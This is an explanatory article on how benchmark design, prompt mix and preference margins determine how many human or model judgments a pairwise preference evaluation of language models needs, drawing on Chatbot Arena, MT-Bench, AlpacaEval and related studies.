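# How benchmark design determines whether preference evaluations can detect improvements in generative models

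## What a preference evaluation measures

A preference evaluation compares two generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, by giving both the same prompts and asking judges which response they prefer. The judges may be people or other language models. Developers rely on these evaluations mostly for open-ended requests (write a cover letter, explain inflation to a child), which have no answer key that a program could use to grade responses. The usual result is a win rate, the share of judgments that favored one of the two models. Public leaderboards rank models on such data, and developers collect it privately to decide whether a change improved a model.

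For example, a team of that second kind might run a chat model, version A, and want to know whether its users prefer a newly trained version, B. The team expects a modest gain at best, so it needs an evaluation that can detect one.

### One comparison, from prompt to win rate

The team draws a prompt from a collection, such as last month's user requests, and each version writes a response. A judge reads the two responses side by side, without knowing which version wrote which, and picks one or declares a tie. The team repeats this with fresh prompts until its budget runs out, then counts the wins for each version and the ties.

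Chance affects every step of a preference evaluation. A different prompt could have been drawn, the models generate their responses partly at random, and judges disagree about the same material. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, four people judged each of about 650 pairs of responses, and one person's choice matched the majority of the other three only 65.7% of the time.

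So it makes sense to treat a single judgment as a random variable. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, sets Y = 1 when the judge prefers B and Y = 0 when the judge prefers A, and defines

$$p = \Pr(Y=1), \qquad \delta = p - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here p is the win rate and δ is the preference margin. A margin of 0 means that judges have no preference on average. Lee computes p only from decisive judgments, which are those that name a winner, on the grounds that a tie doesn't show which model is preferred. A comparison is a near-tie when the margin is at most 0.10 in either direction (a win rate between 40% and 60%).

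Suppose the team collects 1,000 judgments: 432 for B, 368 for A and 200 ties. B won 54% of the 800 decisive judgments, so the estimated margin is 0.04. Some evaluators instead give each model half of every tie, which puts B at 532 out of 1,000, or 53.2%. If a share t of judgments are ties, this method multiplies the margin by (1 − t). Some readers will take "B beats A by 4 points" to mean 52 against 48, but in what follows, 4 points means a margin of 0.04, or 54 against 46.

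### A win rate belongs to prompts, judges and a question

It is tempting to read p as a fact about two models. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate more carefully, as an expected preference over instructions drawn from a particular distribution. With ties set aside and everything else written out, the quantity is

$$p = \frac{\Pr(\text{B preferred})}{\Pr(\text{B preferred}) + \Pr(\text{A preferred})},$$

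where both probabilities run over a prompt distribution (which prompts, with what weights), the models' random responses, and a pool of judges who all answer a stated question. Fill in those blanks and the result is the target quantity, the exact thing the evaluation tries to estimate. For the team, the prompts should be what its users send and the judges should be its users. An evaluation with other prompts or other judges estimates another number, possibly with great precision.

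The choice of prompts alone can greatly change a model's win rate. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% on Python game programming, 66.7% on poetry and 53.3% on film recommendations. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample (the standard error near 50% is about 9 points), but sampling noise does not explain the 43-point range.

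The choice of judges also affects the result, though less in this evidence. In the same paper, experts judged battles between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo that website visitors had already judged. Visitors had preferred GPT-4 Turbo 76.3% of the time, while two experts preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. The experts were also told to check facts with a search engine, so part of the gap comes from the instructions rather than from who was judging. Chiang and colleagues attribute the extra disagreement between visitors and experts mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

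The conditions of a preference evaluation can change even within a single platform. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* attributes shifts in model scores partly to changing user preferences and partly to a new interface.

A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winner was. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that a system can win more than half of its comparisons and still be the one people would rather not use, if its occasional failures are catastrophic.

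The claim "B beats A by 4 points" is therefore incomplete. A complete version would be "On English requests sampled from October's traffic, paid annotators who were asked which response was more helpful chose B in 54% of decisive judgments."

### Four evaluations in common use

Chatbot Arena is the standard example of an open-ended evaluation, in which users write their own prompts. The research collective LMSYS opened it in April 2023 and announced a separate site for it, lmarena.ai, in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The platform later dropped the "LM" and is now called Arena, although most research still uses the old name. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four buttons of the LMSYS period: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The platform chooses both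 models and shows their names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count toward the rankings.

Arena thus has no fixed number of prompts, and the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses. Arena (2026) reported over 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in June. These users are not a random sample, though. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models.

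MT-Bench is a curated benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that its designers selected. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents its 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Every question has a follow-up, such as a request to rewrite the previous answer so that each sentence starts with the letter A.

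People use MT-Bench in two easily confused ways. In pointwise judging, GPT-4 reads one model's answers and scores each turn out of 10, and the benchmark score is the average over 160 turns. GPT-4 scored 8.99 and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. In pairwise judging, a judge compares two models' answers. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 such votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on the answers of six models. Only the pairwise votes give a win rate, which is how often judges prefer one model's answer to the other's. The 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 cannot be converted into a win rate.

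AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, which its designers chose to resemble what visitors asked a demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) traces the instructions to five older test sets, the largest of which, Self-Instruct, supplies 252. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline response to every instruction and also serves as the judge, in place of human voters. For each instruction, the judge produces a probability of preferring the new model's response, and the raw win rate is the average of those probabilities. The default score is statistically adjusted to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of equal length, so it can differ considerably from the raw win rate.

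Arena-Hard uses a fixed list of prompts from Arena and an automated judge. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 Arena prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. They kept prompts with at least six of the seven, dropped topics with low average scores, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for 500 in all. A language model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A newer version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

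### From win rates to ratings

A win rate describes one pair of models. A leaderboard has to order dozens, and many pairs will have met rarely or never. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model m a single number ξ and assumes

$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_m-\xi_{m'})}}.$$

Software then finds the ratings that make the observed votes most likely. Only differences between ratings matter, so two models can be compared through a common opponent. Suppose B beats a baseline 70% of the time and A beats the same baseline 66% of the time. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0.663, the difference is 0.184, and the formula predicts that B beats A in 54.6% of direct comparisons. The 4-point difference against the baseline becomes a lead of 4.6 points over an even split, and this discrepancy grows as both models beat the baseline more often.

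Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same relation on another scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a gap of D points,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

With D = 10, the power of ten is 0.944 and p is 1/1.944, or about 51.4%.

| Elo gap | Win rate | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 0.003 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.014 |
| 28 | 54.0% | 0.040 |
| 70 | 59.9% | 0.099 |
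| 200 | 76.0% | 0.260 |

The gaps at the top of the current leaderboard are at the small end of this table. IT之家's Chinese-language summary *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives Arena's overall ratings for the week ending September 6. Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ± 4. The top ten models were all rated about 1492 or higher, so the leader's predicted win rate against tenth place was around 52%. Against Qwen3.8 Max, in 22nd place with 1480, it was about 54%. The team's hypothetical 4-point margin is therefore roughly the gap between first and 22nd place.

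The win rate implied by two models' ratings depends on how ties are counted. The first Arena leaderboards scored a tie, or a vote that both answers were bad, as half a win for each model, according to code quoted in the Hugging Face discussion *Human level representation?*. Counting ties this way makes the implied win rate closer to 50% than the win rate among decisive votes. If a fifth of votes are ties, an implied win rate of 51.4% corresponds to 51.8% of decisive votes. A single rating also cannot show that a model wins on code but loses on poetry. It averages over Arena's voters and mix of prompts, and the team's users may send entirely different prompts.

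### What a null result can mean

Suppose the team runs a small evaluation and B, the new version, wins 156 of 300 decisive judgments, or 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 58%. The difference is not statistically significant, and someone on the team concludes that B is no better.

A margin of 0 might be accurate. Users may be indifferent between versions A and B, or B may have gained on some prompts what it lost on others.

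But the interval contains 54% as well as 50%. Lee stresses that an inconclusive evaluation is not evidence that two models are equivalent, because the evaluator may have collected too few judgments to detect the difference. Detecting a 4-point margin takes far more than 300 judgments.

The choice of prompts may also be why an evaluation shows little difference between models. Someone who compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat only on film recommendations would have seen a 53.3% win rate for GPT-4 and might have called the models equal, while on multi-threaded C and C++ programming the same judge preferred GPT-4 86.7% of the time. More film prompts would only have measured GPT-4's small advantage on film recommendations more precisely. Similarly, if the team's new version is better at debugging but the evaluation consists of small talk, extra votes will only give a more precise estimate of the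 difference in small talk.

Whether an evaluation detects a difference can also depend on the question judges are asked. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked annotators about stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes. They expected to find five preferences, mainly because they assumed that larger models write better stories. Averaging ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 revealed two of the five. All five appeared when annotators instead estimated how often they would prefer one system to the other. The statistical tests on the ratings already had power close to 1, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would hardly have helped.

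## How the preference margin sets the number of judgments

Small margins are hard to detect because chance alone moves a measured win rate by several points. If judges had no preference between the team's versions A and B, B's win rate over 300 decisive judgments would still fall below 44.3% or above 55.7% about one time in twenty. A true win rate of 54% is therefore hard to distinguish from no preference with that many judgments. More judgments reduce the noise, and the number the team needs depends mostly on the size of the margin.

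### Deriving the sample size

Say the team collects n independent decisive judgments and computes the share that B won. The standard error of this measured win rate (the typical size of its chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1/(2√n) when p is near one half.

The first of the team's two goals is to seldom report a difference between models that judges like equally. At the usual 5% significance level, the team reports a difference only if the measured win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, because chance produces a deviation that large in just 5% of tests of equally liked models.

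Second, the test should usually report a difference that does exist. The probability that it does so is its detection power. For 90% power, the true win rate has to lie another 1.28 standard errors past the cutoff, since a normally distributed estimate falls more than 1.28 standard errors below the true value only 10% of the time. Adding the two distances gives

$$\delta = \frac{1.96 + 1.28}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

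Solving for n gives the sample complexity, which is the number of judgments required for the chosen power:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

Here α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The 2.63 applies to 5% significance and 90% power. Lee recommends this textbook formula for planning preference evaluations.

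A stricter significance level of 1% raises the first z to 2.58 and the constant to 3.72. Accepting 80% power at the original significance level lowers the second z to 0.84 and the constant to 1.96. The 4 comes from the variance of a near-even vote, which is about one quarter.

The margin has by far the largest effect on the number of judgments, because the formula squares it. Detecting a margin half as large requires half the standard error, which takes four times as many judgments because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n.

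| Preference margin | Win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 49 | 66 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 0.04 | 54% | 1,226 | 1,642 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 4,910 | 6,570 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

The row for 0.05 can serve as a check. With 1,051 judgments, the standard error is 1.54 points, so the cutoff is a measured win rate of 53.0%. A true win rate of 55% is 1.28 standard errors above the cutoff.

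To detect the 4-point margin it hopes for, the team needs 1,642 decisive judgments, or about 2,050 in all if a fifth are ties. With 300 judgments, its test had about a 28% chance of detecting a preference for B if B was truly preferred 54% of the time.

Evaluators with a fixed budget can use the formula to find the smallest margin they can reliably detect. This minimum detectable difference is 1.62/√n for n judgments. It is 0.094 with 300 judgments and 0.051 with 1,000. With 500 judgments per pair, which Lee treats as the upper end of a typical Arena budget, it is 0.072.

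Elo gaps convert in the same way. Detecting a 10-point gap, which is a margin of 0.0144, takes about 12,700 judgments. For gaps of up to 50 points or so, a convenient shortcut is

$$n \approx \frac{1{,}270{,}000}{D^2},$$

where D is the gap in Elo points.

The formula requires a value for the preference margin, which the evaluation is meant to measure. The team therefore has to assume a margin, either by estimating it from a small pilot or by choosing the smallest gain it cares about.

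### What could change the number

A different statistical test would not reduce the number of judgments much. If the team only wants to know whether B is better, and would treat "worse" and "equal" alike, it can run a one-sided test. The critical value then drops from 1.96 to 1.645, and the number of judgments needed for a 4-point margin falls from 1,642 to about 1,340.

The amount of evidence a single judgment can provide limits how large the savings can be. Lee measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average evidence that one judgment provides against the hypothesis of no preference. For a small margin δ, the divergence is about 2δ². It is 0.02 at a margin of 0.10 and 0.005 at a margin of 0.05, so four judgments at the smaller margin provide as much evidence as one at the larger margin.

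Lee then shows that for any test, the false alarm rate plus the miss rate is at least ½e^(−K), where K is the total evidence from all judgments. For rates of 5% and 10%, K must be at least 1.2, which requires at least 240 judgments at a margin δ of 0.05. This bound is loose, since the ordinary test needs 1,051 judgments, but it also grows with 1/δ², so no analysis of the same votes can avoid that growth.

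Correlated judgments can make the cost much higher. Lee considers the case in which every pair of judgments has the same small correlation ρ. Then n judgments are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.0001, detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,174 judgments in place of 1,051. With ρ = 0.001, no number of judgments is enough, because even an unlimited supply is worth only 1,000 independent ones.

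Lee looked for correlation among Arena votes on the same prompt and found that it made no practical difference. Few votes could be correlated in this way, because almost every vote on a given pair of models came from a new prompt. The check would not detect other sources of correlation, such as one visitor voting many times.

### The margins that Lee measured

The formula gives the number of judgments each margin requires, but whether preference evaluations are usually large enough depends on which margins occur in practice. Lee's January 2026 study measured margins in several public datasets. For Arena and MT-Bench, Lee used votes that Zheng and colleagues had published in 2023. The Arena sample includes the 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive judgments, and the MT-Bench sample includes all 15 pairs among six models.

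The table gives three percentiles of the margin's size in each distribution, ignoring which model was ahead. One pair in ten has a margin below the 10th percentile. The ranges in parentheses are 95% bootstrap intervals, which Lee calculated by repeatedly resampling the model pairs with replacement and recalculating each percentile.

| | Arena, 34 pairs | Judgments | MT-Bench, 15 pairs | Judgments |
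|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 (0.057–0.186) | 395 | 0.047 (0.007–0.230) | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 (0.088–0.264) | 73 | 0.187 (0.037–0.285) | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 (0.216–0.371) | 26 | 0.285 (0.181–0.403) | 32 |

The typical comparison in these datasets was easy. At the Arena median, judges preferred the better model 82% of the time, and 26 judgments would have been enough to detect that preference. The hard comparisons are in the lower tail, where the data are also sparsest. The interval for MT-Bench's 10th-percentile margin runs from 0.007 to 0.230. An evaluator would need more than 50,000 judgments at the low end and about 50 at the high end.

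MT-Bench has the smaller margin in every row of the table, but the intervals overlap too much to tell which benchmark produces larger margins. Lee still argues that differences are easier to detect on MT-Bench, because preferences there vary less from prompt to prompt.

Six of the 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) were near-ties, with a median margin of 0.072. Reaching 90% power at that margin requires about 500 judgments. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were near-ties, with a median margin of 0.037, which requires nearly 1,900 judgments for the same power. The samples are too small to estimate these shares precisely. Six out of 34 would be compatible with a true share between about 8% and 34% even if the Arena pairs were independent, and they aren't, because the same models appear in several pairs.

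Lee also found near-ties outside chat. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between images that different models generated from the same prompt, 710 of 5,016 comparisons (14.2%) were near-ties. In BigCodeArena, where people can run the code that two models wrote before choosing between them, 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) were near-ties. Lee concludes that near-ties are common across media, even when judges can see whether a program works.

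### How ten votes distort a margin

The image and code shares are weaker evidence than the Arena share because Lee included comparisons with as few as 10 decisive votes. With 10 votes, a comparison counts as a near-tie only if the split is 5–5 or 6–4. If two models are exactly tied, the votes will still split 7–3 or wider by chance 34% of the time, which puts the comparison outside the near-tie band.

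Small samples also inflate the measured margin. Two tied models have a true margin of 0, but with 10 votes their measured margin averages 0.12, because the margin is an absolute value and chance errors in either direction make it positive. An evaluator who put 0.12 into the formula would plan for about 180 judgments to detect a difference that doesn't exist. With 200 votes, the minimum for Lee's Arena pairs, the average for tied models is 0.03.

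The measured near-tie share, however, can be too high or too low. A pair with a true win rate of 70% has a 34% chance of landing inside the band with 10 votes. Suppose, for simplicity, that every image comparison had exactly 10 votes. Lee's 14.2% would then be the expected result if every comparison had a true win rate of 79% and none was a near-tie, or if a quarter of the comparisons had a true win rate of 60% and judges were unanimous in the rest. The image data are therefore compatible with a true near-tie share anywhere from zero to about 25%.

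The code data are probably less distorted. BigCodeArena has 4,731 conversations, an average of about 72 for each of the 66 model pairs before Lee removed ties and conversations that were too short. However, Lee describes the dataset as covering 10 models, which can form only 45 pairs, while 66 pairs would require 12 models.

The image share also differs from the others because each Pick-a-Pic comparison is one pair of models on one prompt, whereas each Arena comparison averages over hundreds of prompts. Two image models could each win half the prompts by wide margins, which would leave them tied overall without a single near-tie in Lee's count. The 14.2% therefore mostly measures how often people disagree about particular images, and it is weak evidence of how often two image models are evenly matched.

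The Arena pairs have enough votes but are not a random selection. Lee notes that comparisons with a clear winner tended to attract more votes, which would make large margins overrepresented among pairs with 200 judgments. To check whether margins drifted as votes accumulated, Lee took pairs that eventually passed 200 judgments and compared their margins after 50 judgments with their final margins. The two had a rank correlation of 0.93, and pairs that were nearly tied after 50 judgments stayed nearly tied.

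That is good evidence that the measured margins are stable, but it doesn't cover pairs that never reached 200 votes. It also doesn't show that the 34 pairs are representative of the comparisons a developer wants to make, which are often between two successive versions of one model.

### When fewer than 100 examples are enough

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) reported in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that a clear preference emerges from under 100 examples. They had professional proofreaders rank summaries by GPT-4, FlanT5-XXL and StableLM of 100 articles from each of three news datasets. With three pairs of models on each dataset, this gave nine comparisons.

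Shaib and colleagues then drew 1,000 random subsets of 25 or 50 articles from each set of 100 and checked whether the same model still won. With 50 articles, it always did, so they concluded that 50 are enough to tell which of two models people prefer.

The margins explain most of the apparent conflict with Lee. In six of the nine comparisons, annotators preferred the winner at least 79% of the time. The formula requires only 31 judgments for a win rate of 79%, so a sample of 50 to 100 is ample. The remaining three look like this:

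| Winner's win rate | Preference margin | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.18 | 81 |
| 58% | 0.08 | 410 |
| 54% | 0.04 | 1,642 |

The formula calls for far more than 100 articles for the last two comparisons. Yet the winner stayed the same in every subset of 50 there too, for two reasons.

The subsets came from the same 100 articles as the result they had to match. Agreement between a subset and the full set therefore shows that those 100 articles give a consistent answer, but not that another 100 would give the same one. If StableLM's true win rate over FlanT5 on one of the datasets were 54%, and each article supplied one independent judgment, FlanT5 would come out ahead in nearly one in five fresh samples of 100 articles.

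The other reason is that Shaib and colleagues checked only which model came out ahead, without requiring a statistically significant lead. Picking the better of two models with 90% probability takes about 0.41/δ² judgments, or 257 for a 4-point margin. That is less than a sixth of the number needed for a significance test with 90% power. This lower standard can be reasonable for someone who must choose one of two models today and loses little by choosing wrong. It is a poor standard for claiming that a new version is an improvement, because even when two models are equally preferred, one will usually come out ahead.

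In the study, Shaib and colleagues paid each proofreader $325 for 100 articles, or $3.25 per article, a fee that also covered questions about factual accuracy and text quality. At that rate, with one judgment per article, the team's 1,642 judgments would cost about $5,300, and detecting a 10-point Elo gap would cost about $41,000.

### The gaps between today's top models

The leading models on public leaderboards are now much closer together than most of the pairs in Lee's data. On November 22, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with a score of 1527, 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (Arena, 2026). Four days earlier, the gap was 5 points (Arena, 2026). The same two models were one point apart in the text leaderboard's category for software and IT prompts (Arena, 2026). Gaps are wider on WebDev, a separate leaderboard where people compare web apps built by models. GPT-6.2 Astra was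 18 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol there on December 4 (Arena, 2026).

| Leaderboard | Total votes | Gap between first and second | Preference margin | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all prompts | 9,241,799 | 7 | 0.010 | 25,900 |
| Text, software and IT | 3,086,586 | 1 | 0.0014 | 1,270,000 |
| WebDev | 218,358 | 18 | 0.026 | 3,900 |

The vote totals are large compared with the figures in the last column, but they are spread across many models. The 427 models on the text leaderboard form 90,951 possible pairs, so 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair. A hundred judgments are enough to reliably detect a margin of 0.16, or a win rate of 66%. Arena's Bradley–Terry ratings address this shortage by pooling each model's results against all its opponents.

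Even with pooling, votes on the newest models are scarce. In a table from around November 18, Arena rated Gemini 4 Carbon at 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and Gemini 4 Argon at 1522 ± 5 from 20,779. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the gap is 4 ± 11 points. Arena lists the possible rank of both models as first to third.

These intervals are about as wide as simple theory predicts. When a model's opponents are about as strong as it is and have well-established ratings, the 95% interval for its Elo rating is roughly ±680/√n, where n is its number of votes. This gives ±10.4 for Carbon and ±4.7 for Argon. On the leaderboard for multi-turn conversations, Arena gave its top model ±25 from 605 votes, compared with ±28 from the formula. An interval of ±1 point would take about 460,000 votes for one model.

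The sample-size formula counts only decisive judgments, so it is better suited to the version of the table that leaves out ties, which made up almost a quarter of the two models' votes. In that version, Arena rated Carbon at 1550 ± 13 and Argon at 1547 ± 7. Carbon had 3,309 decisive votes in total, but detecting a 3-point gap would take about 141,000 direct judgments between the two models. If each model instead faced other opponents with well-established ratings, each would need about twice as many, because the chance errors in both ratings add to the uncertainty about the gap.

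Larger gaps are practical to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth in the same table at 1526 ± 8, which puts it 24 ± 15 points behind Carbon. Testing a gap that size directly would take about 2,200 judgments, which is more than most private evaluations collect but not an extraordinary number.

Successive versions of the same model can be even closer. On the November 22 text leaderboard, Arena scored both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1502. Claude Opus 4.7 was 2 points below its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at the same reasoning setting. Confirming a 2-point difference would take over 300,000 judgments. On WebDev, Arena scored GPT-6.2 Sol 37 points above GPT-6.1 Sol, an improvement that a developer could detect with about 930 judgments.

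## How the mix of prompts sets the average margin

A preference margin is an average over prompts, so a 4-point margin for version B may mean that judges slightly prefer B on everything, or that they strongly prefer it on a few kinds of requests and have no preference on the rest. B may also do worse on some prompts but make up for it with larger gains on others. The overall win rate is the same in each case, but the team would draw different conclusions.

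### The margin as a weighted average

Suppose the team sorts its prompts into kinds, such as coding, writing and small talk. If kind k supplies a share w_k of the decisive judgments and has a margin of δ_k, the benchmark's margin is

$$\delta = \sum_k w_k\,\delta_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

A kind of prompt can be as narrow as a single prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the overall win rate as an average of the win rates on individual prompts, each weighted by how often the prompt occurs.

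The weights are shares of decisive judgments, not of prompts. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, and 40% of the votes on them are ties, compared with 10% on the other prompts. Coding prompts then produce only 40% of the decisive judgments (0.30 out of 0.75).

Elo leads do not average across prompts the way win rates do. If model B leads by 400 points on a fifth of prompts and is level on the rest, its average lead is 80 points. But its win rates on the two groups are 90.9% and 50%, which average to 58.2%, and a 58.2% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 57 points.

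### Dilution

Suppose B is better than A at debugging and no different at anything else. Debugging makes up 20% of the prompts, and judges prefer B on 75% of those, a margin of 0.25 above an even split. The overall margin is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which takes about 1,051 judgments to detect. Detecting the 0.25 margin on debugging prompts alone takes about 42 judgments.

The 1,051 judgments include about 210 on debugging, five times as many as the team would need to detect the difference using debugging prompts alone. The other 840 are equally likely to favor either model, and their random variation obscures a difference that the debugging judgments would show clearly on their own. In general, if only a share w of the judgments come from prompts that show the difference, the overall evaluation needs 1/w² times as many judgments as an evaluation on those prompts alone.

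The multiplier is very large for rare tasks. According to Frick and colleagues, requests about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts. A 25-point margin on SQL therefore adds only 0.0015 to the overall margin, and detecting that would take about 1.2 million judgments. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable leaderboard for SQL alone needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would require about a million Chatbot Arena votes in total.

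Dilution also happens within a category. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. It identified 2,143 math prompts that had a definite answer and on which two language models agreed about which responses were correct. Both responses were correct for 67% of these prompts, and exactly one was correct for 23%. Even among these prompts, then, a model that makes fewer math errors can win votes for correctness on only about a quarter.

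The 42 debugging judgments are narrower in scope than the 1,051, and show only that judges prefer B for debugging. To conclude that users prefer B overall, the team would also have to know that B is no worse at other tasks.

### Cancellation

Now suppose B has a margin of +0.10 on 60% of prompts and −0.10 on the other 40%. The average margin is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, which takes about 6,570 judgments to detect. Testing each kind of prompt separately takes only 263 judgments per kind, and a random sample of about 660 would contain that many of the less common kind. Running two tests increases the risk of a false positive, but halving the significance level for each test to correct for this only raises the total to about 780.

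The votes contain much more evidence of a difference than the average margin suggests. Lee's measure of evidence depends on the squared margins, so gains and losses don't cancel, and this example provides as much evidence per judgment as a uniform margin of 0.10. But a test can use that evidence only if the analyst knows which prompts belong together, and even then it would show only that the models differ, not which is better overall.

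Vote counts alone provide little evidence about how often real models trade places in this way. The 53 models in Jung and colleagues' data form 1,378 pairs, with about 71 decisive votes per pair. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 mid-level topics, which leaves between one and two votes per pair on each topic. Researchers therefore pool votes across pairs and use a statistical model to estimate how each pair would compare on each kind of prompt.

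Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and predict Bradley–Terry ratings for 130 models on that prompt. It predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, would clearly beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on arithmetic and clearly lose to it on suspenseful horror stories.

These are predicted win rates, but Frick and colleagues also tested the predictions on new votes. In January 2025 they entered Arena with a router that sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted rating. The best version scored 1389, compared with 1364 for Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model available to it. If one model had been the best choice on every prompt, no router could have beaten it. The 25-point lead (a predicted win rate of 53.6%) is therefore good evidence that model rankings change from prompt to prompt and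 that some of these changes can be predicted.

It is much harder to establish a particular reversal. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, ranked ten models using Arena votes from the same release. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model lets each rating shift with ten tags that describe the prompt. These are the estimated ranks of two of the models on prompts with a single tag, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

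| Prompt tag | Grok-4 | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1 (1–1) | 10 (6–10) |
| Creativity | 1 (1–2) | 4 (2–9) |
| Real world | 9 (4–10) | 2 (1–6) |
| Problem solving | 9 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) |

Grok-4 clearly leads Qwen-Max on specificity, but the intervals overlap where Qwen-Max ranks higher, so the complete reversal in the estimates is unconfirmed. Arena's most recent large public release of votes at the time of the study was not enough to confirm a reversal between any two of the ten popular models studied, because no model's interval was entirely above another's on one tag and entirely below it on a different tag. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, and the estimates for single-tag prompts are partly extrapolated, since real prompts often carry several tags.

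### When differences between prompts add noise

It seems natural that prompts which favor different models would also make the win rate noisier. With one judgment per prompt, they do not.

Let p_x be B's win rate on prompt x. The between-prompt variance, Var(p_x), measures how much that win rate differs from one prompt to another. If Y is a single vote on a randomly drawn prompt, the law of total variance splits its variance into a part between prompts and an average part within them:

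$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p_x) + \mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)].$$

The between-prompt part equals E[p_x²] − p², and the within-prompt part equals p − E[p_x²]. When they are added, the E[p_x²] terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Any increase in the variance between prompts therefore comes with an equal decrease within them. Here are three very different benchmarks with the same 55% win rate:

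| B's win rate on individual prompts | Between-prompt variance | Average within-prompt variance | Variance of one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% on every prompt | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 75% on a fifth of prompts, 50% on the rest | 0.0100 | 0.2375 | 0.2475 |
| 100% on 55% of prompts, 0% on the rest | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.2475 |

All three need 1,051 judgments for 90% power. A mix of prompts lowers the average margin, which makes a difference harder to detect, but it adds no noise.

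A single vote per prompt also cannot show how much preferences vary between prompts. Lee reports a median within-prompt variance of 0.000 on Arena, because almost every prompt there had only one vote for a given pair of models, and one vote has no spread. The zero is therefore not evidence that visitors would agree about a prompt. The reported between-prompt variance of 0.102 is just p(1 − p), and a margin of about 0.38 produces it whether or not the prompts differ.

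Between-prompt variance does matter when several judges vote on the same prompt. Suppose the team draws N prompts and collects K independent judgments on each. The average of the K votes on prompt x varies around p_x with variance p_x(1 − p_x)/K. Applying the law of total variance to that average, and then dividing by N because the prompts are independent, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)]}{NK}.$$

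With K = 1, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/N, as before. A larger K shrinks only the second term, because extra judges add no information about prompts that the team didn't draw.

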